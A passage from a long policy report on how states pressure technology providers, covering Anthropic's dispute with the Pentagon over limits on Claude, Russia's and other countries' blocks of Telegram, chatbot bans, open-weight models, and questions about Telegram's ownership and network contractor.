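4. A company that supplies the military should therefore accept every lawful use.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei's statement of 26 February acknowledged that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second is partly true. A limit on Claude doesn't stop the Pentagon from building an autonomous weapon with other software, so it isn't a veto over the operation. It comes closer to a veto if the military has to ask permission in a crisis. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably find it alarming.

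Dependence is a problem because a force that has trained with one model can't switch quickly. That is a reason to settle the terms before signing and to keep a second supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many suppliers. The conclusion therefore justifies the Pentagon in insisting on its own terms and buying elsewhere if a supplier declines them. It doesn't justify punishing the supplier across the whole economy, and it gives little support to forcing the company to sell.

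Anthropic's case starts from what a supplier knows about its own product:

1. A developer knows how its model tends to fail.
2. Claude is not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and the law does not yet deal with AI surveillance on a mass scale.
3. A supplier may decline uses for which it thinks its product is unsafe.
4. Anthropic may therefore keep both limits, and the Pentagon may choose somebody else.

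The first premise is sound, though the Pentagon also tests the models and knows far more than Anthropic about combat. The third describes an ordinary commercial freedom, like that of a climbing rope manufacturer to refuse to certify its rope for lifting cars.

The second premise joins two kinds of objection. The objection about weapons is mainly technical and should weaken as models become more reliable. The objection about surveillance is mostly political, because a model that worked perfectly would make mass surveillance more effective. Anthropic's engineers have no special authority on how much a democracy should watch its citizens. The company can still refuse for reasons of conscience, as Amodei did, but "unsafe" is not quite the right word for that objection.

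A demand for "all lawful uses" is less modest than it sounds, because the military's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may rule years later or never. A contractual limit is therefore more useful than it would be if judges reviewed each use in advance. It is still a weak safeguard, since Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak.

### Guarding users and limiting a customer

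Telegram and Anthropic each refused a powerful state's demands and lost access to part of its market. Telegram was protecting its users from the state, whereas Anthropic was restricting the state's own use of Claude. If Telegram had complied in 2017, it would have harmed the people who had trusted it with their messages, but the people harmed if Anthropic complies may never have used Claude or heard of it.

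Podchasov could challenge the order in court himself because it threatened his own privacy. Someone whom an autonomous weapon might select by mistake has no rights under Anthropic's contract, and the contract's limit on such weapons lasts only as long as the company is willing to insist on it. The state also cannot get a key that Telegram withholds from any other company, but if Anthropic refuses a use of Claude, the Pentagon can quickly buy a similar model from a rival.

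Telegram's refusal is therefore a good precedent for an AI provider ordered to hand over its users' conversations, but a poor one for a provider negotiating with an army. Unlike Anthropic, Telegram has never set conditions on what soldiers may do with its service. A rule against using Telegram bots to direct artillery fire would be a closer equivalent to Anthropic's conditions.

Microsoft is a better comparison. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services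 for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It continued to provide other services, including cybersecurity.

Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It could still switch the services off, because they ran on its servers. Anthropic cannot switch off a model already deployed on the Pentagon's systems. The case also shows that a provider may learn late what an army is doing, since Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look.

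The two companies' limits also covered different people. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Anthropic's limit covered mass surveillance of Americans, and its policy allowed some foreign intelligence work. That limit would not have protected Iranians or Ukrainians, although people in a war zone are at least as likely as Americans to be watched by an army and have fewer ways to object.

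Israel was also in a weaker position to retaliate. It was a foreign customer of an American company, and it could move its data elsewhere, as Unit 8200 reportedly did soon after the article appeared. The Pentagon, by contrast, could use its purchasing power and American law against Anthropic. A provider can therefore find it harder to limit its own country's military than a foreign one, even when it applies the same rule to both.

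## Jurisdiction and enforcement when states give conflicting orders

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because the company's offices, staff and many of its customers are in the United States. A state without such ties to a company can still pass laws about it, but may be unable to make it obey. Lawyers therefore distinguish the power to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to enforce it (enforcement jurisdiction). A state may generally make rules about conduct abroad that has a real connection to the state, such as conduct that harms people at home. It mostly can't enforce those rules outside its borders, because its police and bailiffs need another country's consent to act there.

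### The French order against Yahoo

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued the American company Yahoo because people in France could view auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its website. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users out of those auctions and set a fine of about $13,300 for each day it disobeyed. No French court had given a foreign company such an order before, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

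Yahoo did not appeal in France. It asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States, where the First Amendment protects such sales. It won at first, but in January 2006 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case without deciding the free speech question. Opinio Juris' *Ninth Circuit En Banc Dismisses Yahoo! Case* (2006) explains that the majority for dismissal combined judges who thought the court had no power over the French groups with judges who thought the dispute was premature.

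The appeals court still thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could ever enforce a French penalty against Yahoo in the United States, according to Newswatch's *Court rules against Yahoo in Nazi speech case* (2006). But Yahoo had by then largely complied by limiting sales of Nazi items, so France got most of what it wanted. Yahoo had a French subsidiary and French customers, and a company that wants to stay in a market can seldom ignore its courts for long.

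### Fines, local representatives and a sister company's money

Fines are the mildest way to put pressure on a foreign company, and they have not worked on Telegram in Russia. A court fined Telegram 800,000 roubles in 2017 for withholding its encryption keys, and it continued to withhold them. In March 2026 another court fined it 35 million roubles, less than half a million dollars, for leaving up prohibited content. Russian internet providers began blocking Telegram on a large scale within days, so the authorities evidently did not expect the fine to be enough.

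Many states also require a foreign platform to name a local representative, who can receive court orders and answer for the company. Victims and police then have somebody to contact, but the state also has a person it can threaten.

Brazil used both instruments against X in 2024, and then went further. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused and closed its Brazilian office in August, saying that Moraes had threatened its representative with arrest. When X did not name a new representative, Moraes had internet providers block the platform across the country. He also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls along with X. In September the court took about 18 million reais, more than $3 million, from the two companies'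 accounts to pay X's fines.

X blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid what it still owed, and Moraes let it return on 8 October, less than six weeks after blocking it. The block probably did more than the seizure to make X comply, because it cut X off from millions of users, while the fines were small for Musk. But freezing the bank accounts gave Brazil leverage over a company that had tried to leave. It also made SpaceX's other shareholders pay for a dispute they had no part in. Such a seizure is easier to defend when a court has evidence that the owner runs both companies as one business.

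### Russia's failed block, 2018 to 2020

Russia had much less success with its first attempt to block Telegram. A Moscow court ordered the block on 13 April 2018, and Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, began it three days later. At the time, Roskomnadzor blocked a service by giving internet providers a list of its IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Telegram responded by "IP hopping", moving between addresses it rented from Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor then blocked whole ranges of addresses to try to cut Telegram off.

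Ermoshina and Musiani's *The Telegram ban* (2021) puts the number of blocked addresses at 18 million. Leonid Evdokimov, an engineer they interviewed, calculated that Telegram was using just 18 of the three million blocked Amazon addresses; the rest belonged to other people. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia's Internet War and its Collateral Damage* (2018), a Moscow resident describes a weekend when she couldn't buy shoes from Amazon or check in for a flight, and her husband couldn't use Google.

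By 25 April, Roskomnadzor's hotline had received more than 46,000 complaints. A property company estimated its losses at five million roubles after ten days without its website, and the Kennan Institute cites an estimate of $1 billion in damage overall. Meanwhile, Telegram kept working, and users often needed no special software to reach it. Some small internet providers only pretended to block it, and others openly refused.

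Telegram had about 15 million Russian users when the ban began, according to The Moscow Times' *Telegram Retains Users After Russia’s Ban Amid Internet Chaos* (2018). By 2020 it had 30 million, and government institutions had kept their channels throughout the ban. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban that June, saying that Durov had agreed to help fight terrorism and extremism. Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions rumours that he had made some agreement with the FSB. The block's failure is enough to explain the reversal, but it doesn't rule out a secret deal.

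### The second campaign

Russia had meanwhile changed how it blocks services. A 2019 law requires every internet provider to carry filtering boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls, according to Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026). The boxes use deep packet inspection, which recognises a service by patterns in its traffic, such as the size and order of packets. They can identify Telegram without reading messages or knowing the server's address in advance. Providers can no longer pretend to comply either, as Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun convicting those whose traffic bypassed the boxes.

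The boxes can also slow a service instead of cutting it off. Researchers can detect this by sending recorded traffic twice, the second time with its contents scrambled so that a filter won't recognise it, and comparing the speeds. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes an earlier Russian case in which this test revealed throttling to about 130 to 150 kilobits per second at seven of eight test points. At that speed text still arrives, but a short video can take minutes.

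Russia tightened restrictions on Telegram in stages. Roskomnadzor blocked voice calls in August 2025, supposedly to stop telephone fraud, and by October it was restricting the whole service in southern regions. On 10 February 2026 it confirmed that it was slowing Telegram nationwide. Mediazona's *No country for Telegram* (2026) quotes the regulator's demand for "respect for Russia and its citizens" and compliance with Russian law. Durov replied that Iran had tried the same thing eight years earlier and that most Iranians still used Telegram. Meduza (2026) reported that month that officials were still denying plans for a full ban.

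Domańska (2026), in *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs*, reports that Telegram's availability in Russia to people without a VPN fell to 5% in the first ten days of April. In the first quarter, its monthly audience had been over 94 million, only about 1.5% lower than in the previous quarter, partly because at least 40% of Russians were using VPNs.

Daily figures show the damage better than monthly ones, because somebody who turns on a VPN once a month still counts as a monthly user. Telegram had 74 million daily users in December 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. In early April, Durov put the number at more than 50 million, TechSpot reports. BFM.ru's *Охваты Telegram и WhatsApp падают, а Instagram и Discord — растут* (2026) reports a 50% fall between January and May, which would leave roughly 37 million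 if January was similar to December. Durov has an interest in reporting a high number, but his figure is consistent with a steep decline that was still under way in April.

The government's supporters suffered more than its critics. Domańska cites data from Novaya Gazeta showing that pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views in the second half of March, but opposition channels lost only 17% because more of their readers already used VPNs. Soldiers at the front lost a useful means of communication. In a survey by Russia's main business association, 85% of companies called the effects of the internet restrictions "critical" or "significant".

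The authorities then went after VPNs. In mid-April more than 20 Russian services, including the largest bank and the government portal, began blocking users who had one on. Many Russians therefore had to turn their VPN off to pay a bill and back on to read Telegram. Banking apps had failed across the country earlier that month, and industry sources cited by TechSpot suspected that the crackdown on VPNs had overloaded the filters. The new system avoids the crude mistakes of 2018, but it can still disrupt services unrelated to Telegram.

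### The push towards Max

Telegram's users had no official replacement in 2018. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials' tone towards Telegram changed abruptly after the Russian internet company VK launched one, Max, in 2025. Sellers must now install Max on every new phone and tablet. A law of December 2025 requires the managers of apartment buildings outside Moscow to use it to contact residents, and schools and universities have threatened students who refuse to install it. Max also keeps working when the authorities shut down mobile internet for all but approved services.

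Many Russians distrust Max. In March a technical analysis found that its Android app checked whether a VPN was active and sent the result to Max's servers. Mediazona reported that officials had bought separate phones just to install Max, and confirmed that Russian units in Ukraine had orders not to use it because it wasn't secure enough.

Max passed Telegram in monthly users in June, Проскура reported, although Domańska had judged in April that it had failed to become popular because registered users made little use of it. In September the two services together carried 692 million of the 1.42 billion posts on Russian social media, according to rb.ru's *Max и Telegram стали крупнейшими источниками публикаций в соцмедиа* (2026). Distrust evidently didn't stop people from using an app they needed for daily life. Businesses have not abandoned Telegram, though. Российская газета found that labelled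 advertising there rose by 2% in a year even as its audience shrank.

No Russian law forbids people to use Telegram, and many reach it through a proxy, a server that relays their connection. By late November the filters seemed to be getting more effective. *Прокси для Telegram живут считаные минуты* (2026), an article on the Russian cybersecurity site SecurityLab, reports users' complaints that even new private proxies stop working within minutes, while other websites on the same server stay reachable. Nobody has yet confirmed this with large independent measurements.

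Telegram is also helping its users bypass the block. In November it told bot developers to accept payment for digital services only in its own currency, but exempted VPN bots in "authoritarian countries", according to Meduza's *Telegram to bar in-app card payments for digital services* (2026).

The second block has roughly halved Telegram's daily audience, but it has not made the company obey. On 27 July, according to OCCRP, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said officials were still in contact with Telegram about restoring the service, but its representatives were not engaging actively. Two days later the FSB announced its charge against Durov.

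### India's block over leaked exams

Sixteen countries had restricted Telegram by July 2026, some for reasons unrelated to war, according to Коммерсантъ's *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). In June India temporarily blocked it nationwide because criminal networks were using it to sell what they claimed were leaked questions from the national medical entrance exam. The exam agency, which had cancelled the results and scheduled a new test, called the block a "last resort" after attempts to have Telegram remove only the leaked material had failed, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *הדומינו התחיל* (2026).

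Telegram has more than 150 million users in India, and Durov objected that the block punished them instead of the cheats. He said Telegram had removed hundreds of channels connected with the leaks. The government was trying to solve a real problem, and selling exam questions does most of its damage in the few days before the exam. But the block cut off millions of people who had nothing to do with the exam. It also affected users in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, who reported disruption after Indian networks changed their settings to enforce it.

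India's complaint concerned an exam held on a particular day, so it would end once the exam was over. A government at war can give reasons for a block for as long as the fighting lasts, and Russia's reasons now also include personal data and fraud, which will remain concerns after a ceasefire.

### App stores

A state can also ask Apple or Google to remove an app from their stores. Both companies refused to remove Telegram when Russia asked in 2018. Apple has since removed many VPN apps from its Russian store at Roskomnadzor's demand. By April 2026 a monitoring project had counted 761 missing apps in the category that includes VPNs. Apple said in 2024 that it might no longer be able to run a store in Russia if it disobeyed lawful orders. That is a reasonable argument for obeying them to keep the store open, but each removal makes it harder for Russians to reach anything the government blocks.

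Apple also hurt the Russian government. On 3 June 2026 it removed Max from the App Store, according to Teraz.sk's *Durov kritizuje ruskú internetovú cenzúru* (2026). Russia had spent a year moving its citizens to Max, a national app that iPhone users got from an American company. Two days later Durov wrote that censorship had pushed Russia further from "digital sovereignty", as The Moscow Times' *Telegram Founder Durov Slams Russia’s Internet Censorship* (2026) reports. Max still became the largest messenger that month. Removing an app from the App Store generally doesn't delete copies already on people's phones, and it doesn't affect Android phones.

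Telegram disappeared from the App Store for some hours in August 2026. In Коммерсантъ's *Дуров прокомментировал временное удаление Telegram из App Store* (2026), Durov blames an extortionist who posted illegal content on the service. If he is right, one hostile user briefly caused the removal that Russia had failed to get from Apple in 2018.

The app stores also influence what Telegram contains. Telegram first hid Hamas's channels in the versions it distributes through Apple and Google. Durov attributes the new payment rule for bots to the two companies' terms, according to Charter'97's *Durov Has Allowed Users In Authoritarian Countries To Pay For VPNs* (2026).

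### Arresting an executive

The effect of an arrest warrant depends heavily on where the executive is. After French police detained Durov, Telegram began fulfilling far more American requests for users' data. No fine or block in Russia had produced a comparable change. Russia's warrant has no direct force while Durov stays in countries that won't hand him over, although it limits where he can safely travel.

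Arresting an executive can get results quickly because an executive can change a company's policy everywhere. The objection is that a government that jails a manager for refusing an unjust order may also get the order obeyed in countries that would never have allowed it. French magistrates have to justify their measures to judges, but the pressure works just as well for a state whose courts obey the government.

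### Countries that AI providers don't serve

AI providers have often left a market before its government could demand anything. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither list has included Russia or China. In July 2024 OpenAI began cutting off developers who connected from unlisted countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms from places such as China.

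A government has little leverage over a provider with no office, income or permitted users in its country. But refusing to serve a country also excludes the people who most need an independent source. A Russian who wants to ask an assistant about the war can easily use Yandex's Alice, while using ChatGPT requires a VPN and a way around OpenAI's own checks, so the Russian government benefits from the exclusion without having to block anything.

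### National blocks of chatbots

China was the main state blocking AI services in an early measurement. In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, Berger and Shavitt (2024) examined 61 web addresses for these services in March and April 2024. They queried more than 850,000 DNS resolvers, the machines that turn a website's name into a numerical address, and checked whether the answers were right. For ChatGPT, 97% of the answers from mainland China were wrong, compared with 0.2% in Hong Kong. Fourteen of the 61 addresses appeared to be blocked. The addresses for Claude and Google's chatbots were not among them, but people in China may still have been unable to use these chatbots, since a state can block a service in other ways and the provider may refuse users there.

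The same researchers found no nationwide block in Russia. Some internet providers blocked the page for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, probably as a side effect of Russia's ban on Facebook.

Democracies have blocked chatbots too, usually for a short time and with a list of demands. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off for users in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. In January 2026 Indonesia blocked Grok over sexual deepfakes and let it return about three weeks later, after X promised improvements. These blocks worked better than Russia's partly because the authorities asked for changes the companies could accept.

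In July 2025, a Turkish court took a narrower approach and blocked a number of Grok's posts that insulted President Erdoğan and others. The court could block individual posts only because Grok posts publicly on X, where each answer has its own URL. If Grok had made the same insults in a private chat, the court could have blocked only the whole service.

A hosted model is in some ways easier to block than Telegram. Its users usually have accounts, often linked to a phone number or payment card, and no major provider has fought a national block by repeatedly switching IP addresses. But blocking the chatbot's website doesn't stop a translation company from sending text to the model through the API from a foreign server.

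### Models that nobody can recall

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority also acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, over its handling of personal data. The DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had already published the weights of its new R1 model, and other companies were soon running copies on their own servers. Italians could use the model through those companies without sending DeepSeek any data. This was arguably a good result for the authority, since it objected to how DeepSeek handled Italians' data, not to the model itself.

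If an army downloads an open-weight model to choose targets, no court can have that copy disabled, not even one in the developer's own country. A state can still block websites that distribute the weights, but that only slows people who don't have a copy yet. China apparently blocked Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites; in Berger and Shavitt's test, 98% of the Chinese answers for it were wrong. A state's remaining option is to act against whoever runs the model, which it can do at home but not across a front line.

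| Instrument | Messaging platform | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Works if the company has money or business in the country | Works if the provider sells to customers there, since it has contracts to lose | Can deter the next release, but existing copies keep running |
| Local representative | Useful, because someone can have a post or channel removed | Less useful, because correcting an answer may mean retraining the model | Little use, because the representative has no control over copies |
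| Network block | Strong, but many users get round it with VPNs | Strong against the chatbot, weaker against businesses that connect through foreign servers | Weak, because a downloaded copy needs no connection |
| App-store removal | Stops new installations, but copies on phones remain | Weaker, because people can use the website | Very weak, because computers can run the model without a store |
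| Arrest of an executive | Strong, because managers can change policy everywhere | Strong, because managers can alter or withdraw the model | Weak, because managers can stop only future releases |
| Sister company's assets | Strong if the owner has another business in the country | The same, though many providers have no sister company there | Can pay a fine, but can't bring back the weights |

The instruments are thus weakest against the models that armies can use most freely. A government that relied on them alone would mostly discipline providers that had kept some control over their models. Publishing weights also lets a developer put its model beyond the reach of an unjust government, which helps a dissident with a copy on a laptop as much as it helps an army.

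### When obeying one state means disobeying another

A company can often satisfy two governments by following each one's orders only in that government's territory. The EU bans RT, while a Russian court held Meta's treatment of Russian state media against the company. A platform could hide RT's channel in the EU and leave it open in Russia. This approach fails when both states claim authority over the same users or each demands that its order apply worldwide.

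Suppose a channel collects residents' accounts of Russian shelling in Mariupol, a Ukrainian city that Russia occupies and claims as its own. Russia orders the platform to remove the channel, saying it spreads false information about the Russian army. Ukraine orders the platform to keep the channel available in Mariupol, because the accounts may be evidence of war crimes. The platform can't obey both orders, and has four options.

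The platform could block the channel locally. That would normally be the best compromise, since each state's order would apply in its own territory and people elsewhere would be unaffected. Here, the platform must first decide whether to treat Mariupol as Ukrainian or Russian territory. If it relies on the network a phone connects to, users in the city will probably appear to be in Russia, and the platform will have decided a question of sovereignty in the occupier's favour through a technical default.

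Removing the channel worldwide is simpler, but it would let Russia decide what people in Kyiv or The Hague may read. If every government could do that, only content that all of them tolerated would remain. Worldwide removal makes sense for images of child abuse, which nearly every country prohibits, but not for the accounts of an army's victims just because that army objects. A platform that gives in should at least keep a copy as evidence for investigators, though readers would still lose access to the channel.

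If the company withdrew from Russia, it would not have to carry out the order, but its readers in Mariupol would lose every channel instead of only the one the order covered. Withdrawal is more reasonable when a company's staff are in danger or a state is using its service to find people.

The company could also defy the order and accept the consequences. Telegram did this successfully in 2018, and did it again in 2026 with much worse consequences. Defiance works only if the company has no employees or bank accounts within the state's reach and its readers know how to get around a block. A company that meets those conditions should leave the Mariupol channel up. Otherwise, it would do better to hide the channel in that country, tell readers which government ordered this, and preserve the contents.

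An AI provider could face the same two orders about an answer. Russia might require the provider's assistant to deny the shelling, and Ukraine might forbid the denial. The developer of an open-weight model could obey neither order in the copies that other people run. The provider of a hosted model could give users on Russian networks the Russian version and everyone else the Ukrainian one. This would look like local blocking but is considerably worse, because a platform that hides a channel only withholds information, while the provider would be telling users a falsehood in its own words. If the provider can't risk giving the true answer, it should tell the user that a government order prevents it from answering.

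## Ownership and control: who can put pressure on the owner

A government that can't enforce an order against a company can sometimes get what it wants through the company's owners or contractors. A buyer friendly to the state may acquire the shares, a contractor may copy the traffic, or the owner may comply to protect another business. These risks involve four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | What it allows | Who has it at Telegram |
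|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | Appointing managers, selling the company | Durov |
| Day-to-day control | Deciding what to delete, disclose or build | Durov and the staff he chooses |
| Control of infrastructure | Watching, copying or interrupting traffic | Telegram and, to a disputed extent, its contractors |
| Leverage over the owner | Threatening or rewarding the person who decides | Any state that can arrest him, and perhaps his lenders |

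At VKontakte, the social network he founded before Telegram, Durov had day-to-day control without owning most of the shares.

### How Durov lost VKontakte

Durov launched VKontakte in St Petersburg in 2006 with two partners, and it became Russia's largest social network. By 2012 he owned only about 12% of it, but he still controlled it because Mail.ru Group, an internet company in the billionaire Alisher Usmanov's business empire, let him vote its 40% stake.

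In December 2011, during protests over a disputed parliamentary election, the FSB asked VKontakte to close opposition groups. Durov refused and posted a picture of a dog in a hood as his official reply. In April 2013 his partners sold their 48% of the company to United Capital Partners, an investment fund whose head sat on the board of the state oil company Rosneft. That December, by Durov's account, the FSB demanded personal data about the organisers of groups supporting the Maidan protests in Kyiv, and he refused again. In January 2014 he sold his shares to an executive in Usmanov's group, who passed them on to Mail.ru. The company dismissed Durov as chief executive in April, and he left Russia. Mail.ru bought the fund's stake in September.

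Every transfer was a private sale, so the state never had to confiscate anything. Durov is the main source for the claim that he lost the company because of his refusals, although he published what he said was the FSB's written demand. The fund had also accused him of using VKontakte's resources to build Telegram, and that dispute might have ended his job anyway. But it doesn't explain why both large blocks of shares went to buyers on good terms with the Kremlin. Since December 2021, companies linked to the state gas producer Gazprom have controlled VKontakte's parent, now called VK, which later launched Max.

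### Telegram's single shareholder

Durov says he is Telegram's only shareholder, so nobody can buy out his partners, as happened at VK in 2013. This also means a state needs to pressure only one person. No board or group of investors could have overruled him when he changed Telegram's policies after his arrest in France.

A sole owner still needs money. Telegram raised $1.7 billion in 2018 by selling rights to a planned cryptocurrency. American regulators stopped the project, and in 2020 Telegram agreed to return more than $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million fine. It then sold more than $1 billion of bonds in 2021 and $1.7 billion in May 2025, the latter partly to replace earlier debt. Buyers could convert the 2021 bonds into shares if Telegram went public, so its lenders might have become part-owners.

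Some of the lenders were Russian. Komersant Ukrainian's *Investigation* (2025) repeats a finding by the Russian investigative outlet IStories that Durov received funding from Russian state banks and oligarchs after the cryptocurrency project failed. It names VTB and Alfa Capital. In January 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Western sanctions had frozen about $500 million of Telegram's bonds in a Russian depository. Durov replied that bondholders are not shareholders and that no Russian investors had bought the 2025 bonds.

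He is right that bondholders have no vote. Lenders gain influence mainly when a company needs to borrow again, and holders of frozen bonds are poorly placed to lend more. The debt is therefore weak evidence of Russian influence today, though it may have mattered more in 2021.

IStories also found that Durov had visited Russia more than 50 times between 2015 and 2021, despite his claims that he had not gone back. Some of those visits must have taken place while Russia was trying to block Telegram or had only recently stopped. The visits gave officials many opportunities to threaten him or make him an offer, but they don't show that anyone did. They also make his account of his independence less reliable.

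The United Arab Emirates has more obvious leverage. Telegram's developers work there, Durov is a citizen, and Abu Dhabi's state investment company Mubadala bought some of the 2021 bonds. No public evidence shows that the Emirates has used this leverage to influence Telegram. It has attracted far less suspicion than Russia, perhaps because it is not a party to the war in Ukraine.

### A contractor with access to the traffic

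In June 2025 IStories and its partner OCCRP reported that Global Network Management (GNM) maintained much of Telegram's network equipment. The company is based in Antigua and Barbuda and has supplied Telegram with more than 10,000 IP addresses, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Its owner, Vladimir Vedeneev, is a Russian network engineer whose other companies have worked for the FSB. He had also served as Telegram's chief financial officer and had authority to sign contracts for it, according to Mediazona's *End‑to‑end suspicion* (2025).

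Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that GNM filed in 2018 against the owner of a Miami data centre. Somebody had broken into the server room there and stolen nearly 1,500 memory cards from Telegram's equipment. Vedeneev told the court that half of GNM's staff were in Russia.

Telegram replied that it owned all its servers, that its own employees maintained them and that unauthorised access was impossible. IStories (2025) countered that the court file listed the servers as GNM's property. The file is less clear than that, since Vedeneev also testified that GNM installed "client equipment", which sounds like equipment belonging to Telegram. But he said GNM provided technical support for it afterwards, which is hard to reconcile with Telegram's claim that its own employees maintained the servers.

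Vedeneev's access matters because the Telegram app attaches a number, the auth_key_id, to every encrypted message it sends. The number identifies the device's encryption key but does not reveal what a message says. Anyone who can observe the connection can easily recover the number. The security firm Symbolic Software found in tests that it stayed the same when a user restarted the app, changed networks, or turned on a VPN or Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. An optional feature replaces the visible number about once a day, but an observer can see the change and link the old number to the new one.

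Symbolic Software's *On Our Telegram MTProto Review* (2026) describes how an observer could use this number to track a journalist. The observer records the number on several networks. The journalist then registers by name for the wi-fi at a press conference, and the registration links the number to the journalist's name. The observer can then search old records for the number to find where the journalist has been. Secret chats don't prevent this, because the number is outside their encryption.

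GNM commissioned this review, and Vedeneev apparently submitted it to a Swiss court in a lawsuit against the founder of IStories. The reviewing firm's confirmation of the weakness is unusually convincing because the firm had insisted on full control over its conclusions and contradicted its client on the main technical questions.

It was much more critical of the suggestion that Russian intelligence was using the weakness, and called that suggestion speculative. By the same reasoning, it argued, people should suspect Signal, which runs on Amazon's servers, because Amazon has contracts with the CIA. The comparison is fair in that a business relationship does not prove spying. But Signal adds a layer of encryption to its traffic that Telegram lacks, so an observer on the network learns less from it. Vedeneev also told IStories (2026) that an FSB officer oversaw him and that his staff quickly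 answered the agency's requests to identify internet users. He said these answers concerned customers of Russian internet companies and never Telegram's data.

In its latest denial, Telegram says that none of Vedeneev's companies has worked since 2021 in the data centre that stores Russian and European users' information. Even if that is true, a company can observe traffic on the cables leading to a data centre without entering the building. Vedeneev told IStories that he provided all of Telegram's communication channels and could capture the traffic if he wanted to.

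Nobody has shown that he did. Mediazona notes that the investigation produced no documents or forensic evidence of surveillance. Lawyers at the Russian human rights group First Department have seen many cases in which the FSB somehow obtained their clients' Telegram chats, but a careless user, an informer or a hacked phone could explain those. Whoever its contractors are, Telegram could remove much of the suspicion by adding the extra encryption, which Symbolic Software considers a well-understood change.

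### Ukraine's ban on official devices

On 19 September 2024, nine months before that investigation appeared, Ukraine's cybersecurity coordination centre banned Telegram from the official devices of government employees, soldiers and operators of critical infrastructure, except for people who need it for their work. According to the National Security and Defense Council's notice, *The NCCC has decided to restrict the use of Telegram* (2024), Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, gave the centre evidence that Russian special services could read users' personal messages, even deleted ones.

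The notice calls the evidence "substantiated" but doesn't describe it. Budanov's claim also goes well beyond anything IStories or Symbolic Software found, since following a device is much easier than reading its messages. Russian access to infected or captured phones could explain some of what he saw. The security service told the same meeting that Russia was using Telegram to spread malware.

The ban was still reasonable. An army doesn't need proof that an enemy can read an app's messages before banning it from official phones, because soldiers can use something else and a leak could kill them. Russia's FSB made a similar argument in February 2026, saying that using Telegram in areas of military operations endangered Russian troops because Ukrainian intelligence could obtain information through it, as The Record's *Ukraine pushes tighter Telegram regulation, citing Russian recruitment of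 locals* (2026) reports. Both agencies may be right, since hacked phones and careless soldiers can give information to either side. If so, leaks from one side are poor evidence that the other controls Telegram.

### Recruitment and bill 11115

On 22 February 2026 a police officer aged 23 died in an attack in Lviv, in western Ukraine, which also injured 25 other people. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, blamed Russia for organising the attack and said that it had found the attackers through Telegram. The next day Interior Minister Ihor Klymenko said Telegram was the most common means of recruiting people for sabotage and terrorist attacks. He put its share at "about half", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Interior minister and SBU dpty head believe it's advisable to restrict* (2026).

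That was a rough estimate, and it is little evidence of who controls Telegram. Recruiters look for a popular app where they can stay anonymous, whoever owns it. According to the news site RBC-Ukraine, Andrii Nebytov, a senior officer in Ukraine's National Police, said in June that even blocking Telegram completely would not end the recruitment.

Bill 11115, which Mykola Kniazhytskyi and other members of parliament introduced in March 2024, tries to deal with both recruitment and Russian influence. A platform would have to:

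- disclose its owners and sources of funding when the national broadcasting regulator asks;
- appoint a representative in Ukraine if it falls under neither Ukrainian nor EU jurisdiction; and
- respond to the regulator's requests and restrict content that breaks the law.

A platform that refused could be fined, and state bodies and banks could no longer use it. A parliamentary committee unanimously backed the bill on 25 March 2026, according to Sereda's *A parliamentary committee has backed a bill to regulate Telegram*. The latest known stage is the committee's recommendation that parliament consider it in first reading. A separate bill to ban "hostile" software failed on 30 June, with 195 of the 226 votes it needed, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

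The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, gave an opinion on the May 2025 text at the committee's request. In *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine*, its consultant Avdieieva (2025) found that requiring platforms to disclose their ownership is compatible with EU law in principle, but criticised how the bill would do it. A platform would have 45 days to answer the regulator's request, and the regulator would treat silence as proof of a non-transparent structure, even if the platform had never received the request. The bill would also classify a structure as non-transparent if it included Russian citizens or companies. Avdieieva points out that in that case the regulator knows who the owner is and objects to him for another reason.

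This confusion could matter for Telegram. Durov has Russian citizenship as well as French and Emirati, so he might disclose everything and still fail the test. On the other hand, the bill covers ownership and funding, while the best-documented doubts about Telegram concern GNM, a contractor. A truthful list of shareholders would not mention GNM, because Durov is the only shareholder.

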